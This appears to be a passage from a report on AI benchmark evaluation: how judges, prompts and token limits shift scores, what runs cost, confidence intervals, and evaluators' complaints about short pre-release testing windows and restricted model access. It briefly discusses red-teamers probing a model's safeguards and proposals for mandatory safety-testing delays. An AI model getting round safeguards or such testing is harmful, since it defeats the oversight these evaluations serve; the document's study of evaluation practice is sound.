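A new judge may also change the scores without changing the ranking much. When *Omni-Persona* (2026) tried a different judge on 11 models, most scores fell, but the two judges' rankings on the main measure had a correlation of 0.91. Rankings are less stable in matters of taste. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often reordered the models.

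### Ranking the fields

The table ranks the fields by typical effect where there is a figure for it. Ease of recording assumes a standard harness.

| Field | Typical effect | Largest effect | Ease of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and version (agents only) | 14 points (median on GAIA's harder questions) | Nearly 48 points | One line, or a link to custom code |
| Token limit and share of answers that hit it | 19 and 30 points in two tests of reasoning models with tight limits; little for other models | 81 points | The limit is in the log; the share takes a simple count |
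| Exact prompt | 6 to 7 points (medians) | 76 points for an old model, 40 for recent ones | Already in the log |
| Inference engine and version | 3.3 points (median) | 16.6 points | One line |
| Scoring rule, including unreadable answers | 1.3 points (median) | 99.8 points | Metric and harness version, or a link to custom code |
| Judge model and its instructions | 1.2 points on average, 12.7 on disputed answers | Can reorder models in matters of taste | One line and a saved prompt |
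| Temperature and answers per question | No typical figure | 40 points for one model | Already in the log |
| Reasoning effort, hosted provider | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | One word each |

The order is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different models and benchmarks and the researchers were often looking for problems. Several of the largest effects are mistakes that affected one model out of ten. Sorting by the largest effect would move the scoring rule from fifth place to first. The details also interact. For example, a tight token limit lowers the score of a model that reasons at length but may not affect another model. A reliable ranking would need one study that varied all the details on the same models and benchmarks.

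*Beyond Exact Match* (2026) compared three factors on a single task, extracting product details from text. The scoring rule changed the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.121, the prompting method by 0.024 and the choice of model by 0.005. But the task is narrow, and the choice of model may have mattered so little because the models were similar.

The evidence is good enough to choose the fields for a short record, but not to put them in exact order. It supports requiring the harness, scaffold and engine or provider, with version numbers where they exist, and the exact prompt, token limit and scoring method. Evaluation Cards' basic reproducibility check would therefore need to add the prompt and the engine. Temperature matters less in most of these experiments, but keeping it takes no extra effort.

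### More fields or saved answers

Saved instance-level data can replace some fields and correct some mistakes. In the HELM re-run, the data exposed the mismatched questions and the empty answers, which an overall score would not have revealed. Berriche and colleagues point out that anyone with the raw answers can apply a new scoring rule without running the model again. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing item scores because comparing two models' scores on each question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. For agents, full transcripts show even more. Princeton University researchers used them to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in a customer-service test, which the accuracy scores could not show.

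Evaluators should save the untrimmed answers. For Pythia, the item-level record contained only the empty answers, and the original text was kept in a lower-level file.

Readers should also be careful with results for single prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports regrading the same answers with the same judge on Arena-Hard, a test that compares two models' answers to 500 prompts. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2 percent of the prompts, which readers could not detect from one saved run.

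Evaluators can't always publish this data. Berriche and colleagues themselves shared their scores and settings through Every Eval Ever but withheld the questions. A group that withholds data can still keep the full log and re-score the answers when someone questions the result.

For users of a standard harness, saving the log is probably a better use of time than filling in many optional fields, since the log already contains most of the settings. A group with its own script should first record its software versions and provider, because nobody can reliably work these out from the answers later.

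## Cost accounts: what running, repeating and documenting an evaluation costs

Saving a log costs an evaluator almost nothing, but the run that produces it can cost thousands of dollars. The cost of a reporting standard therefore depends mostly on whether evaluators can meet it with runs they have already paid for. Researchers have published good figures on the cost of runs, some on the cost of repeating them, and almost none on the hours that documentation takes.

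### The price of one run

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Ghosh, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents prices gathered in April for about a dozen benchmarks. One of its main figures is about $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports spending this sum on 21,730 rollouts (attempts by an agent at a task) with nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per rollout. Ghosh and colleagues treat the $40,000 as the price of testing each of the 81 combinations of model and benchmark once.

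Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total at about $46,000 for 242 runs. Ndzomga used the costs that HAL itself had recorded, so this is a second count of the same spending, although Ghosh and colleagues call it an independent reproduction. It is higher than the earlier total because HAL had added runs in the meantime. Ndzomga also reports that testing one agent once on eight of HAL's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in API fees (what companies charge for the use of their models), which matters more to a small group than the total.

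The GAIA figure of $2,829 is the cost of the most expensive run of that benchmark on HAL in April 2026, before any discount for text the model had already processed. That run appears to have used an agent built on OpenAI's o3, which scored 28.5 percent. Another agent scored 57.6 percent for $1,686, and the cheapest run cost $7.80.

Ghosh and colleagues added up the costs of running PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. An agent based on OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper in API fees, and grading by another model costs $66 per paper, which makes $9,320 for the whole benchmark. Twelve hours of GPU time per paper add about $360 to that total, so their estimate of roughly $9,500 is reasonable. A version that doesn't run the agent's code costs about $4,200 but measures less.

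Some of these prices are for models that are now old. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes newer ones from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs recent models with one scaffold. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200 to run on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, more than any model the firm had tested before. Running the firm's full index, which then combined ten benchmarks, cost $9,940 for the same model and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

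| Test | One evaluation | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | October 2025 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 | April 2026, for the older model o1 |
| GAIA on HAL | One agent | $7.80 to $2,829 | April 2026 |
| GAIA with OpenHands | One agent, 165 tasks | $122 to $1,305 | June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands | One agent, 500 tasks | $715 to $935 | June 2026 |
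| SWE-bench Multimodal with OpenHands | One agent, 517 tasks | $641 to $2,270 | June 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | About $2,200 | June 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5, ten benchmarks | $9,940 | June 2026 |

The cost of an evaluation depends less on the number of tasks than on the model, the scaffold and the amount of reasoning. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. Running 50 of its tasks on HAL cost up to $1,600, more than running all 500 with OpenHands cost for any of the three models. On Online Mind2Web, one agent scored 40 percent for $1,577 and another scored 42 percent for $171.

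A small group can save a lot by choosing its settings carefully. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per index task at maximum reasoning effort and $2.72 at the next setting down, while its score fell only from 66 to 65. A group that does this should report the effort setting, or readers will assume the result is the model's best.

Even prices need to be reported with details of the tasks they were measured on. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a later page on the same model, gives $10.85 per task. The model's score on the index had also dropped, from 66 to 50, so the firm had probably changed the tasks, and the new figure doesn't mean that the model's price had nearly tripled. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives $6.24 per task for OpenAI's model, but anyone who compares that with the $3.76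 from September could be comparing results from two different tests.

### Cheaper models, but not cheaper testing

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying token counts by the prices at the time. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, although there are too few data for SWE-bench Verified to rule out no change. Yet the cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose, because evaluators were testing larger models that reason for longer. For the top-scoring models, that cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

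Waiting a year therefore helps a group that wants to study a known level of ability, since a cheaper model will probably have reached it. It helps much less if the group wants to test a particular closed model, because companies rarely change the price of an existing one. Waiting also delays the result, and Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, warned that new abilities soon become cheap enough for many people to use. Cottier's rough guess, given in a short talk, was that testing these abilities thoroughly and on time would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, far more than a university group could pay.

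Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish what their tests cost. Token counts are probably the best thing to record, because readers can apply any price list to them and many harnesses log them already.

### What a confidence interval covers

One run is enough for a confidence interval over tasks, such as the range of 74 to 89 percent for 83 correct answers out of 100. For a score p on n questions, one standard formula for the 95 percent interval (Wilson's) is:

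[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

How wide the interval should be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the document, an interval based on the simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the larger population of questions.

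The distinction affects how much an evaluator should spend on repeats. In the example of the 400-question chemistry exam, the variation between questions (B) was 0.151 and the average variation between answers to the same question (W) was 0.055. Both count towards the uncertainty of generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so B drops out, and with K runs the standard error is:

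SE = √[W / (nK)]

| Claim | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's accuracy on this exam | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Its accuracy on chemistry questions like these | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |

Repeats are worth the money if the group wants to know precisely how the model does on this exam, but they add little to a claim about chemistry in general. With a single run, the group has only one answer per question and can't estimate W, so it has to report the wider interval or pay for at least some second attempts.

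Keller and colleagues also try generalized linear mixed models, which estimate question difficulty along with model ability. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. It takes statistical skill more than computing power. A group that has tested only two or three models could probably fit it using other people's item-level results, if those results are public and the settings match.

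Neither kind of interval covers the choice of harness, prompt or scaffold. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the interval around LLaMA 65B's score of 63.7 percent would be less than one point either way, but the EleutherAI harness gave a score almost 15 points lower. A report that gave this narrow interval without naming the harness would have looked precise but misled anyone who compared the two scores.

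### What repeated runs cost

Evaluators have to run an agent more than once to find out whether it succeeds every time. Ghosh and colleagues calculate that running everything on HAL eight times would cost about $320,000, instead of $40,000 for a single run. They also calculate that running one agent eight times on PaperBench would cost more than $75,000.

The extra runs can change what a buyer would conclude. Ghosh and colleagues cite an agent that scored 60 percent on a single run of τ-bench, a test of customer service, but 25 percent when a task counted only if the agent solved it in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60 percent chance of solving each task on every run, 0.6⁸, or 1.7 percent, would have passed. The agent must therefore solve some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, which can't be seen from its single-run score.

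An evaluator can repeat only a sample of the tasks. If HAL's operators ran a random fifth of the tasks eight times and the rest once, the cost would rise 2.4-fold, to about $96,000, assuming the sampled tasks cost the same on average as the others. The estimate of reliability would be less precise than if they ran every task eight times, but the evaluation would cost less than a third as much.

Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, use a pilot to decide how many times to repeat each question. They run 100 random questions ten times each, then choose the number of repeats, K, so that the variation within questions, W, divided by K is much smaller than the variation between questions, B. For the chemistry exam, K = 4 would bring W/K down to 0.014, less than a tenth of B. But the pilot needs 1,000 answers, equal to two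 and a half runs of the whole exam. It makes more sense for a test the size of MMLU, where it would add about 7 percent to the cost of one run.

The costs of different requirements are easiest to compare on a single benchmark. These are the extra costs for one agent on PaperBench, based on Ghosh and colleagues' prices:

| Requirement | Extra work | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the model, scaffold, settings and judge | Copy them from the log | Labour only |
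| Give a confidence interval over tasks | Apply a formula | Labour only |
| Check the grading with a stronger judge, o1 | Grade everything again | About $16,600 |
| Report the variation over eight runs | Seven more runs | About $66,500 |

The last two items are much too expensive for most academic groups. A standard could still require every evaluator to state the number of runs and who or what, if anything, checked the grading, since reporting "one run, no check" is honest and takes little effort.

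### Why set-up labour weighs on small groups

Labour is a different problem, because much of it doesn't depend on the number of runs. Suppose that an evaluator needs F hours to learn a format and set up an export, and then v hours to record each run. With n runs, the labour per run is:

c(n) = F/n + v

If F is 40 hours and v is half an hour (both numbers are invented), a group with five runs spends 8.5 hours on each, while an organisation with 500 runs spends 0.58 hours. The standard requires the same record from both, but each record takes the small group about 15 times as long.

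A converter mostly lowers F. If it brought F down to four hours (also an invented figure), the labour per run would change as follows:

| | 5 runs | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Without a converter | 8.5 hours | 0.58 hours |
| With a converter | 1.3 hours | 0.51 hours |

Each evaluator saves 36 hours in total, which is 85 percent of the small group's work but only 12 percent of the large group's. Funding converters is therefore a good way to help small groups in particular, provided they use a harness that has one.

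A group with its own script still faces the full F. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for every test item. Its project, OpenEval, already has a program that checks the data and is developing an AI-assisted converter that could help such groups by handling formats the existing converters don't. Current coding agents could probably write most such converters quickly, though someone who knows the test has to check that the fields mean what the converter assumes.

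How much these hours matter also depends on what the test costs to run. At a hypothetical wage of $40 an hour, the small group's 42.5 hours without a converter cost $1,700. If its five runs are on SWE-bench Verified, at around $800 each, documentation adds over 40 percent to the cost of the runs. If they are short question-and-answer tests at about a dollar each, documentation costs about 340 times as much as the runs. Documentation therefore adds proportionally more to the cost of the cheap tests that small groups can afford.

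### Who has counted the hours

Real values for F and v are hard to find. No one seems to have published how long evaluators take to fill in any of the proposed records, with or without a converter.

The closest account comes from Abbas and colleagues, who spent eight months maintaining inspect_evals, an open repository of more than 70 evaluations written for the UK AI Security Institute's harness. Volunteers add benchmarks in five-week cohorts, each with one project manager and five to ten engineers. The engineers spend a week learning the process, then write a plan that covers the benchmark's scope, method, scoring and checks. Once the manager and another volunteer have reviewed the plan, the engineers write the code, test it and submit it with a report.

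Documenting one benchmark takes at most five weeks, and probably far less, since most of that time presumably goes into programming and testing. Abbas and colleagues don't say how many hours a week the volunteers work or how many of those hours go into the plan and the report. The volunteers are also porting other people's benchmarks, which should take longer than describing a test they had just run themselves.

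The account is more informative about the extra work that missing records create. Before accepting a benchmark, the maintainers compare its scores with the published ones and investigate if the gap exceeds 5 percent. They say such investigations are fairly common because authors leave out settings such as the temperature or the exact service they used. The original author could have recorded a setting in a minute, but without it someone else may have to investigate, and every later user may have to repeat that work.

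However, some of the discrepancies under investigation may be sampling noise. To save money, contributors often test only a random subset, limited to $100 or to 10 to 20 percent of the data. On 80 of the chemistry exam's 400 questions, even a perfect copy of the test would differ from the published score by more than five points about three times in ten. Item-level results would prevent this where better metadata would not, because the maintainers could compare scores on the same 80 questions.

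Kapoor and Stroebl report cutting evaluation time from weeks to hours, but the saving comes from a shared harness that runs tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, so it is little guide to how long documentation takes. Batzner and colleagues note that researchers who want to analyse many published results can need weeks to put the data in order first. This is also an estimate without recorded hours, and it covers time spent by readers of the results rather than by evaluators.

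A timing study would be cheap. Someone could ask 20 groups to record one finished evaluation each, with half the groups using a converter, and to note how many hours it took.

### Running fewer tasks

Evaluators can also save money by running less of a benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues report that this works very well for static tests, in which a model answers fixed questions. Many of the questions are largely redundant, so one method could estimate MMLU scores from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2 percent. On Stanford's HELM, researchers cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking.

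Agent tests are harder to shrink. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved, since tasks that everyone passes or fails don't distinguish between agents. This reduces the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ghosh and colleagues know of no general method for shrinking benchmarks in which the test involves training a model. In The Well, a set of physics simulations, evaluating one new model design takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, which cost about $2,400 in GPU time.

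Later work has improved on the figures for agents, with some conditions. Shi and colleagues stop a run as soon as a small program predicts with high confidence that the agent will succeed or fail. This saves 13 to 26 percent of the steps and shifts an agent's score by one or two points on average. Early stopping can also be combined with methods that remove whole tasks.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses successive halving, which tests all the candidate agents on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones and spends the rest of the budget on the others. On SWE-bench, it reached its target for choosing an agent at 6.6 percent of the full cost. A group that wants to publish a score for each agent can't save as much, because the agents dropped early get only rough scores.

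These methods make reporting more important, because a score on 100 chosen questions is a different measurement from a score on the full set. Evaluators should record which tasks they ran and whether a program predicted any of the outcomes.

### Does sharing records save money?

Supporters of shared records argue that sharing saves more money than it costs, because groups can stop repeating each other's tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in Every Eval Ever would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They assume 230,000 runs of 1,000 questions each, with 100 tokens of input and 20 of output per question. Of their estimates, the two highest add 60 percent for a model that grades the answers.

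| Assumed model | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A very cheap model, no judge | $0.018 | $4,140 |
| A mid-priced model with a judge | $0.96 | $220,800 |
| An expensive model with a judge | $1.60 | $368,000 |

Batzner and colleagues think the lowest figure is unrealistic and call the estimate conservative. It is certainly conservative for agents and reasoning models. HAL's 242 runs cost about $46,000, but at $0.96 each they would have cost $232. But many runs in the collection may have used small open models or no judge, and the middle price could be too high for those.

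The larger problem is that repeating all 230,000 runs would cost more than sharing the results saves. Sharing saves money only when someone would otherwise have paid for the same run and can use the stored result instead. Nobody was going to repeat every run, and a researcher who needs the model's answers can't use a record that has only the total score.

Ghosh and colleagues go further, claiming that using each result twice on expensive benchmarks would "put more money back in the ecosystem than every compression technique combined". Their own compression figures can be used to test this claim. Sharing each run between two users who would both have paid for it cuts spending by half, while compression that makes a test r times cheaper cuts spending by 1 − 1/r.

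| Type of benchmark | Compression | Saved by compression | Saved by using each run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static questions | 100 to 200 times | 99 to 99.5% | 50% |
| Agents | 2 to 3.5 times | 50 to 71% | 50% |
| Training a model as part of the test | About 1 time | About 0% | 50% |

On agent benchmarks, then, compression saves at least as much as twofold reuse. Reuse saves clearly more only when the test involves training. For expensive benchmarks as a whole, 3.5-fold compression saves more if agent benchmarks account for over 70 percent of the spending. The claim could be true of some budgets, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report that share, and their figures don't support the claim as a general rule.

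Ghosh, Mai and Leshem Choshen, three of the article's four authors, also helped to write *Every Eval Ever*, and the article ends by asking readers to deposit their results there. This interest, which they disclose, doesn't make the benchmark prices wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with their claim about savings, for which they offer no data.

Nobody has measured how often groups pay for the same run twice. Ghosh and colleagues describe a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay for overlapping tests, and Abbas and colleagues say that organisations waste computing power this way. Neither paper gives a count. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues audited, only 1.8 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Duplicated runs are rare in that public collection, though they may be common inside companies and research groups that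 never publish them.

Some duplication is also worth paying for, because a developer's stored score can't replace an independent check. Batzner and colleagues, for example, found the problems in HELM's old results by running the tests again. Shared records could make such checks cheaper, since a group could repeat a sample of the tasks and compare the answers one by one.

The best evidence for reuse comes from research that would hardly exist without it. Ndzomga's study of cheaper testing relied on HAL's results, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* also analysed HAL's benchmarks. Shi and colleagues trained their program on more than 21,000 recorded attempts by other people's agents. At HAL's average price, producing that many would have cost nearly $39,000. These methods for shrinking agent tests depend on published results, so compression is not really an alternative to sharing.

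### Who pays and who gains

Most of the savings from sharing go to other people, including groups that compete with the evaluator for publications. Suppose the small group spends its 42.5 hours on five records and 20 later users save three hours each (again, invented numbers). The field gains a net 17.5 hours, but the group is still 42.5 hours worse off.

Every Eval Ever offers contributors credit for their work. It lists their names, and those who contribute substantially to a release can become co-authors of the paper about it. This credit is useful to a doctoral student, who needs publications, but much less useful to a small firm. It also rewards large contributions more than small ones, such as five runs from a group that tested something unusual.

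According to the accounts of inspect_evals, the UK AI Security Institute paid for development and maintenance, and the charity Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers. The volunteers' own hours don't appear in any budget, which may be partly why nobody knows how many they worked.

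## Testimony: what evaluators say about time, access and paperwork

Nobody has measured how long evaluators spend on documentation, so the best evidence on whether it delays their tests is what they say about their work. When they talk to journalists or comment on draft standards, they complain about short deadlines and restricted access to models but hardly mention paperwork.

### Days instead of weeks

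Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers now get only days to study a new model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get. Researchers often have to share one API endpoint (the connection through which software sends requests to a model) with other testers. The AI company limits requests, so the testers soon hit the cap and can't finish a large test in time.

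Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. An evaluator who annoys a company could lose access to its next model, so "you have to stay on their good side". Chan also blames voluntary access for the high cost of benchmarks. That seems at most partly right, since agent tests are also expensive on publicly available models.

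The Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety non-profit, described similar restrictions in its comments on draft EU rules for model evaluations. It said that outside evaluators can typically only send a model requests and read its answers, and cannot examine its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its internal computations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders also often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

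In late 2026 the largest developers release new models every few weeks, so evaluators have little time to publish results on a public model before the next one is out. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. A university group that spent three months on the older model would have published its results when many users were already switching. Late results can still show how models fail, but they are less useful to someone choosing a model.

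### What twelve interviewees wanted to know

While developing Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people between February and April 2026 about what they needed from evaluation reports. Six worked in industry, four in government, one at a non-profit, and one in both academia and civil society. The total of 12 comes from the main text and the list of participants, but the abstract gives it as ten.

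The interviewees treated some missing facts as blocking their work and others as merely useful. Reuel and colleagues report this by theme, not field by field:

| Concern | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Whether someone else could repeat the test | 11 of the 12 |
| Which part of a benchmark a score comes from | 10 of the 12 |
| Who reported the score | All five policy interviewees |
| Whether scores for different models are comparable | Four, from both the technical and the policy side |
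| How the scoring worked | Four technical interviewees |

The paper also has profiles of typical readers, which suggest how the answers divided. Technical evaluators can't repeat a test if settings such as the temperature are missing. Officials mostly need to know who reported a score and its main weaknesses, and may not need the settings at all. A record that serves both groups is therefore longer than either needs.

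Existing documents caused difficulty mainly for readers. The policy interviewees had little time to piece together technical details from several places, and one, the head of policy at a non-profit, called the time Evaluation Cards saved "huge". This praise is weak evidence, because the researchers had recruited the interviewees through their own networks and were presenting their own website.

The interviews provide even less evidence about the work of writing reports. Reuel and colleagues complain in their introduction that filling out forms duplicates effort, but they do not attribute the complaint to an interviewee. Their interview guide includes a question about what is most frustrating about evaluating models but none about how long documentation takes. Interviewees could therefore ask for more information without having to consider how many hours someone else would spend providing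 it.

### Responses to NIST and the EU

The best-argued responses to NIST's consultation on AI 800-2, its draft on benchmark tests, propose more work for evaluators, even though the consultation was a chance to object to the workload.

Researchers at Princeton University want reports to cover reliability as well as accuracy. Evaluators would run each task several times, reword the instructions, change the data format, simulate technical faults and ask the agent how confident it is. They would then report separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers' own study took over 500 benchmark runs on 14 models, or about 36 per model. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only marginally, which is a good reason to report both.

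The researchers don't discuss how a smaller group would pay for all this. They publish their results on the website of HAL, the agent leaderboard, so they are used to testing on a scale that few academic groups can afford. Some of their other requests take little effort, such as not presenting a single run as proof that an agent is reliable. Others add work that is easy to overlook. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident, so anyone who reports predictability may first have to check the key.

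The National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) has the support of 17 other civil rights and civil society organisations. NFHA wants stricter standards for AI systems in areas such as housing, lending and healthcare, including tests for discrimination, separate results for each legally protected group and compulsory monitoring after release.

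NFHA bases some of its requests on its own test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. When its staff checked the raw data by hand, they found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that a company may retire the model that grades the answers, which would break the evaluation. Any small group that relies on a hosted grading model faces this risk, which is a reason to save the original answers.

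Testing for discrimination can multiply the number of runs. An evaluator who asks a model the same 400 questions once for each of five racial groups needs 2,000 answers. NFHA also wants legal and compliance teams to help design evaluations, and a two-person group has neither. But NFHA's strictest requests concern high-stakes uses, so a group that runs a mathematics benchmark could ignore most of them.

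The Box Commons, a little-known group, also wants additions. Its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommends treating safe behaviour as a separate subject of evaluation and considering tests used for certification, because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on the results.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, responded to an earlier NIST outline of a testing standard by asking for the standard to be voluntary, flexible and practical (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*). None of its eight recommendations would remove anything, and they include adversarial testing, continuous monitoring after release and checks on a model's origins. In response to the same outline, Hugging Face (2025) told NIST that evaluation also includes exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. This suggests that a single template won't suit every evaluation, which is different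 from objecting to the template's length.

No public response to AI 800-2 seems to ask for fewer requirements, but evaluators may still find the workload unacceptable. The guidance is voluntary, so anyone who dislikes a practice can ignore it without writing to NIST. Responding also takes time, which the evaluators most worried about paperwork lack. Apart perhaps from The Box Commons, the respondents are a leading university, a coalition of advocacy groups, a national business lobby and a company with millions of users. Doctoral students, small testing firms and evaluators from poorer countries are missing.

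The EU's AI Office chose the participants for its July workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) appeared on 12 June and gave people nine days to apply. The office looked for experience in high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models or a strong record of writing on AI governance. Members of its existing network of evaluators who could show a focus on the topic only had to mention their membership. Although this is a sensible way to find experts, evaluators who would struggle to prove their qualifications were unlikely to get a place, so they probably had little say when participants discussed scoring external evaluators.

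Nearly all the people and organisations quoted here have interests in the outcome. Apollo Research argues for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with an employee's access, and is taking steps to become one. Mowshowitz lists Apollo among the assessors that OpenAI signed up in November. The Princeton researchers recommend their own framework, and NFHA campaigns against discrimination. They may all be right, but people with no stake rarely write to NIST or talk to Axios, so this testimony is good evidence that a problem exists but a poor guide to how common it is. Nobody quoted here gives a figure in hours, so we can't tell from their statements whether documentation takes an evaluator three hours or three days.

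### A ten-day window

The effect of paperwork on testing depends on how long the window is and on what else is holding up the work. Suppose that writing a full record takes a team three days, during which it can't test. (This figure and the others in this example are invented.)

| Testing window | Days left for testing | Share lost to paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 27 | 10% |
| 10 days | 7 | 30% |
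| 5 days | 2 | 60% |

If a company shortens a team's window from 30 days to ten, a form that was a minor nuisance takes up nearly a third of the remaining time. But the team loses 20 days to the shorter window, far more than it loses to the form.

Paperwork may reduce testing by less than this if the team is waiting for the model anyway. Suppose the endpoint accepts 2,000 requests a day and each request produces one answer, so the team can collect 20,000 answers in ten days. It loses 6,000 of them if it stops testing for three days to write, but none if a script keeps sending questions in the meantime. Sharing the endpoint equally with one other team would mean 10,000 fewer answers, a bigger loss than the paperwork causes even if testing stops.

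Someone looking for ways around a model's safeguards has to read each answer and think of the next attempt, whereas a benchmark can run unattended. Paperwork therefore takes the most time away from hands-on testing, especially if the tester works alone.

The team could also write the record after the window closes, which would take no testing time but would delay publication by three days. If the model comes out as testing starts and a new one replaces it after six weeks, a score published on day 10 is current for 32 days and one published on day 13 for 29 days, or about 9 percent less. This is a modest loss for a leaderboard. The delay matters more before a release, when findings could arrive too late to influence the decision, but the team can tell the company what it found before writing the full record.

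The team should, however, record on the first day which version it is testing and whether the safeguards are on, because it may be unable to find out once its access ends.

### Three ways to save time

The table compares three remedies for the ten-day window. It assumes that the team does its paperwork inside the window unless the remedy lets the team do it later, and that an automatic log or a minimal record takes half a day.

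| Approach | Days of testing | Total days of paperwork | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, written by hand | 7 | 3 | Takes time from testing |
| Automatic log | 9.5 | 0.5 | Misses whatever the software didn't record |
| Preliminary result with a minimal record | 9.5 | 3 | Readers may never see the correction |
| Window of 20 days | 17 | 3 | Needs the developer's consent or a law |

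An automatic log saves the most labour. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a similar approach for outside researchers who find faults in AI systems. Software would fill in some fields of a standard form when the researcher submits it, and other fields would be optional. They argue that researchers often don't know what to report, when or to whom. If so, a good form can save researchers time, even though filling it in takes time.

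The log still omits the evaluator's reasons, and someone has to check it for dangerous test questions and the developer's confidential information before publishing it. For a long agent test, that check could use up much of the time saved.

Alternatively, the evaluator can publish a preliminary result with a minimal record and complete the record later. The minimal record could include the few fields that the re-run experiments give reason to require, such as the exact prompt and the token limit. The evaluator should also state the number of runs and label the score as preliminary. The evaluator could then add explanations, human checks of the grading and comparisons with human performance by a fixed date. Every Eval Ever's rules on partial and corrected records already allow much of this.

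Fewer people read a corrected score than the original. A leaderboard can replace the number, but the old one will remain in news stories and screenshots. The evaluator also has little reason to finish the record once the result is published and another model needs testing. A minimal record reduces the damage if it includes the setting that caused the mistake. For example, anyone who saw the five-token limit next to GPT-5.4's score of 0.3 percent would have had reason to doubt the score.

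Preliminary results are riskier in safety tests. If a first result wrongly suggests that a model can't help with an attack, the company may release the model before anyone corrects the mistake. Staged reporting therefore suits public leaderboards better than tests that inform a release decision, unless the evaluator first finishes the checks that could change the conclusion.

The third remedy is a longer guaranteed window for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum that would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that involve long tasks or large groups of agents, are hard to find quickly. A company would have to file a digital fingerprint of a new model version's weights with an auditor, then wait out the period before using that version internally for anything but safety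 testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for instance if the company needed a corrected model to counter a harmful one.

Companies that are racing each other will probably resist any fixed delay. The details of the rule can also create bad incentives. annawang decided against a stricter rule that would also have stopped the company from training the next version during the wait, partly because companies would then have submitted fewer versions for testing. Because the developer would carry out the tests, outside evaluators would gain time only if the rule also gave them access. A longer window would not help a university group that starts testing after release.

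Evaluators can adopt automatic logs and preliminary results without anyone's permission, and the two work well together because the log contains most of the minimal record. A longer testing window would add much more time, but only developers or governments can grant it.

### Is access the tighter limit?

Access probably limits evaluators of unreleased models more than paperwork does. Documentation would have to take a very long time to do as much harm as losing two or three weeks of a testing window. None of the testers Axios quotes mentions forms, though they may not have been asked about them.

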